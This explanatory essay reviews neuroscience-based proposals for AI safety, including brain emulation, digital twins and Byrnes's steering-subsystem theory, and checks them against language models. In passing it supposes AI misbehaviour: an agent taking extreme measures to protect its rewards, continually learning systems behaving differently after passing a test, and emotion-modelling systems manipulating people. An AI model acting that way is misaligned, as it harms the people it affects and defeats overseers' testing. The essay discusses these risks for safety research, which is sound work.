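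Emulation is also unlikely to arrive in time to help. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, concludes that it will not come soon and may come only after AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter* estimates that even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would take at least six months and more realistically over a year. It would also cost about $40,000 an hour to run, far more than hiring the person it emulates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The roadmap called for a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. The Fugaku run has since achieved one, but without a complete mouse connectome, because none exists yet.

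### Copying how the brain represents things

A sensory digital twin is a network trained to predict how neurons respond to sights or sounds. Adversarial perturbations rarely fool people, so a good model of the human visual system might also be hard to fool. Researchers could use the model directly or study it to find out where the robustness comes from.

Such a model usually has a "core", which processes the image and is shared by all the neurons, and a "readout" of weights for each neuron. Mineault and colleagues found that the share of a neuron's predictable variation that the model explains follows the formula

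$$\text{share explained} = R^2\,\sigma(a\log t + b\log R^2 + c)$$

Here $t$ is the recording time, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $R^2$ is the most the core could explain. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. If $R^2$ is 0.6, the model cannot explain more than 60%, however long the recording from one neuron. Improving the core requires data from many neurons and animals.

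Projections from ten published studies suggest that researchers would have to record a neuron for 3 hours in monkey V1, 8 in mouse V1 and 26 in monkey V4 before a model could explain 80% of the predictable variation in its responses. A session with current electrodes lasts three or four hours, but a good core, the part of the model shared across animals, can shorten the time needed. With a core trained on eight mice, a model needed only 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to match one trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. The projections apply to ordinary images, mostly similar to those used in training, and not to images designed to fool a network.

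Mineault and colleagues tested whether robustness would transfer by training "student" networks to imitate a robust artificial "teacher" network, which stood in for the brain. In the test with the least data, a student that learned only the teacher's answers was right 45% of the time under adversarial attack. Also matching the teacher's internal activity on normal inputs raised this to 62%. Training the student directly on adversarial inputs, the standard defence, gave 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In a similar test with small photographs, noise in the teacher's activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it, which is a bad sign for a method that would rely on noisy brain recordings. Most studies of brain-like vision models, including those with a V1 front end, compare them with undefended networks, so they can't show whether the brain offers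 anything better than the standard defence.

An embodied digital twin would copy a whole animal. Its builders would train a model to predict the animal's next brain state and movement from the previous ones, then put the model in a simulated body. An early version is a virtual rat controlled by a network that learned to imitate real rats' movements. The network's activity came to resemble that of the rats' motor circuits. The hoped-for safety benefit rests on the premise that only a small share of possible intelligent systems are safe, and that brain data and a body would steer training towards them. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that this premise needs careful examination. Matching brain activity might make the system better at moving without making it safer.

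These proposals are also limited by the amount of brain data. The roadmap found about 100,000 hours of freely available brain recordings of all kinds. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 years, whereas the computing power used for AI grows tenfold in two or three years.

A more modest idea is to fine-tune existing AI models on recordings of people's brain activity. A network trained only on people's answers may learn shortcuts to them, and brain activity might show how people reached their decisions. Mineault and colleagues think recordings would be worthwhile if they revealed something that behaviour does not, such as intent, or provided more information for the same money. By one estimate, a person's behaviour conveys at most about 10 bits of information per second. The best speech decoders with electrodes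 in the brain reached about 13 bits per second, and the best fMRI decoder about 7.

Fine-tuning models on brain data has had mixed results so far. Fine-tuning speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories improved them on tasks that depend on meaning. Another group fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. As of 2024, nobody had clearly shown that brain data improves a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

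### Modelling the mind without its cells

Cognitive architectures are explicit models of how people reason. In the roadmap's version, researchers would write them as probabilistic programs, which use chance to represent uncertainty. Suppose a program states that people carry an umbrella 90% of the time if they expect rain and 20% of the time if they don't, and that they expect rain on half of all days. Run forwards, it simulates behaviour. Run backwards from the sight of an umbrella, it infers that the person expects rain with a probability of

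$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

An engineer can read such a program and test each part separately, which is hard to do with an ordinary network. Experts have so far written these programs by hand for narrow tasks, and the roadmap proposes training large models on human behaviour to write them automatically. If this works, it could make AI systems easier to check. But a program that predicts people's choices may not reason the way they do, and a program used only to describe a separate AI system may not match what that system does internally.

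The roadmap also proposes training AI systems on a sequence of tasks that retraces evolution, from moving and sensing to cooperating. Supporters compare this to domestication, since dogs get along with people partly because both species have brain circuits for social life. They also argue that intermediate goals make it easier to find a safe system. Finding one correct path through 20 yes-or-no choices could mean trying about a million paths, but four known waypoints divide it into five stretches of 16 paths each, or 80 in total. The calculation assumes we already know the right waypoints, and it would apply equally well to a search for a dangerous system.

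Interpretability research borrows only methods from neuroscience, so it doesn't require any explanation of the brain to hold for AI systems. Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers have already taken up many of neuroscience's insights. They see more unexplored potential in neuroscientists borrowing tools developed for AI.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

The remaining proposal is to identify the brain's goals and give suitable ones to AI. Recordings from the cortex may not reveal those goals. The roadmap cites a study of two language networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. The two networks predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well, so researchers could not tell from these results which goal, if either, the brain shares.

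The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and much of the striatum. It begins life with little useful knowledge and learns from experience, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

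On this view, the most useful explanation of an adult's cortex describes what trained it. For example, we can explain why a woman speaks Dutch better by looking at her childhood in Utrecht than by studying her ion channels. Similarly, Byrnes would look for the source of kindness in the innate signals that reward a child for certain kinds of contact with other people.

There is an obvious difficulty. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but an innate circuit cannot contain the concept of a scientist. Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the roadmap, explains Byrnes's solution in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem contains many circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Laughter is one of the best-developed examples:

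1. A parent tickles a baby. Innate circuits detect slight danger in a safe setting and trigger laughter.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict the laughter.
3. It keeps the inputs that improve its predictions and weakens the others.
4. Years later, a joke activates some of the learned patterns that predict laughter. The steering subsystem can respond to the prediction without any concept of a joke.

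Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for everything from goosebumps to crying. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, much like the value in a reward prediction error.

Byrnes's safety programme is to identify the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings, edit them, and build them into a future AGI that learns as the brain does. The roadmap adds that human drives differ from the rewards in most AI training because there are many of them, they change over a lifetime, and some weaken as a need is met. For example, an agent might get a reward of 10 for its first paperclip, 9 for the second and so on. The eleventh would be worth nothing and the twelfth would have a negative value, so the agent would have no reason to turn the world into paperclips. It might still take extreme measures to protect the ten it has, which is one reason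 he cares more about social drives than about limits of this kind.

### Evidence for the two subsystems

Marblestone had already suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. He cites several findings in support of Byrnes's version:

- A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Innate instructions should need many specialised parts, while a general learner should need fewer.
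- Other experiments on mice have identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company and that control mating.
- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre.
- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird learned from an adult. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal.

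The songbird is the best of these examples because it shows that an animal can compute a reward by comparing its behaviour with something it has learned, but it doesn't show that the brain uses general-purpose Thought Assessors. The variety of cell types is weaker evidence, since the hypothalamus and brainstem also regulate temperature, hormones and breathing, which could require many cell types. Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated and that testing them would take large brain-mapping projects.

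### Complicated circuits with simple jobs

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes argues that we can build a brain-like AI without understanding how neurons work, because a circuit's workings can be hopelessly complicated even if its useful function is simple enough to program. He mentions a 1996 experiment in which simulated evolution designed a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit did its job, but used its components in strange ways and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. The workings of neurons could be even more complicated, because evolution can use any physical side effect they have.

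Byrnes's main biological example is the crustacean stomach circuit, which produces a rhythm through a very complicated mechanism. He says he could write a rhythm in one line of code. For instance, a program could switch on the circuit's neurons in the right order without simulating channels or synapses. Using average timings from lobsters, it would switch on the PD neurons at the start of each 1.5-second cycle, LP after 0.8 seconds and PY after 1.1.

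But this timer does only part of what the real circuit does. The crab's rhythm also changes speed with the water's temperature, which may be useful to the crab. Byrnes can reply that a programmer could add this once someone noticed it, but it is hard to know when the list of useful functions is complete. He may also overstate how mysterious the circuit is, since researchers can explain the order in which its cells fire. He relies on a book's account of the circuit and says he did not check the book's references.

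The argument is most convincing for the cortex, which Byrnes regards as a fairly uniform system for learning, predicting and choosing actions. Anything useful the cortex does should help with one of these, so there should be an understandable reason why it does it. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, an instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499. Evolution would keep it, but there would be no simple explanation of exactly what it computes.

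This exception complicates his safety programme, because these regions hold the social drives he most wants to copy. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes says that understanding our social instincts is probably unnecessary for building AGI but would be very helpful for making it safe, and that they will be harder to understand than the cortex. If so, developers could reproduce the brain's learning ability before anyone knows how to give an AI good motives. In his later writing, which the roadmap quotes, Byrnes describes the innate circuits as "relatively simple". Both statements could be true if most human kindness comes from a few simple drives, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that.

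### Whether the brain runs an algorithm

Borrowing an algorithm from the brain requires that the brain has one. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* (2026), the neuroscientist Romain Brette disputes a related idea, arguing that the brain cannot literally be a computer because nobody can program it. In his account, evolution does not write instructions for a purpose, and the genome does not list the strengths of synapses. Learning follows its own processes, so a cat can't reprogram itself to play chess.

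Some theorists reply that a network of simple units can compute any logical function if someone chooses the right weights. Brette answers that this requires someone outside the network to set the weights and then leave them fixed. A pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, but that doesn't make it a computer. In a brain, the synapses keep changing while the animal acts, so the distinction between a program and its execution exists only in the model.

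Byrnes accepts part of this. In February 2026 he wrote that "computer" is a misleading word and that the brain is a machine that runs an algorithm, like a mechanical adding machine, which adds without separate software. He estimates that 0.2% of the neurons in the central nervous system deal directly with physical inputs and outputs, such as light and muscle contraction. He argues that we could in principle replace the other 99.8% with a radio link to a fast enough computer running the right program, and the person would be just as capable. This wouldn't work for a spleen, because its job is not to process information.

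The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Something can carry out an algorithm without being programmable, and Brette treats whether brains compute as a separate question. To undermine Byrnes's research programme, he would have to show that some mental ability depends on a feature of living tissue that no program could reproduce.

The computer on the other end of the radio link in Byrnes's thought experiment could be simulating every molecule in the brain. That would satisfy the thought experiment but give engineers nothing they could use. For his programme to work, Byrnes would also have to show that there is an algorithm compact enough to understand, with social drives that people can separate from the rest.

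### Checking the premises against language models

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, many of his premises are false of today's language models.

| Premise | The brain, according to Byrnes | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps learning as it acts | True | False: the weights normally stay fixed after training |
| Innate circuits supply the rewards | True | False: the models have no innate drives, and developers choose the training signals |
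| Many different signals train different parts | True | Mostly false: the first stage of training uses one error, for predicting text |
| A learned predictor turns concepts into rewards | True | Sometimes: some developers train a model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as rewards |
| The training signals shape what the system tends to do | True | True |

Byrnes's explanation of human kindness therefore does not apply to language models. They learn about guilt and loyalty from text by people who feel them, so a model can represent these feelings without having the drives that produce them. *Will whole brain emulation matter* treats learning from human writing as an advantage, since it already gives models a rich understanding of human values. But a model can represent these values without acting on them, so understanding them is not enough to make it safe.

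Byrnes's general advice to study what trains a system applies to AI, where it is easier to follow because developers can inspect their own training data and rewards. They could also try a reward inspired by human drives, but they would have to test it on the model itself, because evidence that it works in people would not show that it works in a system that learned mainly from text.

Byrnes expects language models to fall short of AGI and developers to turn to more brain-like designs. Marblestone notes that Byrnes's account of the brain may have little to offer AI safety if this prediction is wrong. Language models have kept becoming more capable, which makes the prediction look less likely to be right. Brain-like systems would also bring new problems. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) warns that systems that keep learning are hard to certify, because a system may behave differently after it passes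 a test. It adds that systems built to model emotions could manipulate people.

### Could the research make unsafe AI arrive sooner?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation would help humanity only if it fully succeeded. Before then, researchers would learn to copy some of the brain's mechanisms, such as how neurons change during learning. AI companies could use those mechanisms to build more powerful systems long before anyone could emulate a trustworthy person. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the emulation would increase this risk, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work as it does in a human.

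*Will whole brain emulation matter* is also sceptical of emulation but rates this risk as small. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. This estimate is an average, so it may not apply to a project that nearly succeeds, which is what worries the critics. The critics accept that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but attribute this to how little neuroscientists understand.

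At least one company is looking for such ideas. Flourish, founded in 2025, has its own neuroscience laboratory and wants to build AI that uses far less energy than language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes Flourish's talks with investors. More efficient AI could spread faster even if it were no more intelligent.

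The risk depends on what researchers study. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm if nobody tries to extract the learning algorithm. By the same reasoning, studying the steering subsystem should be safer than studying the cortex. But Marblestone suggests that AI developers in general could learn from the brain's training signals, so work on innate drives could make AI systems more capable as well as safer.
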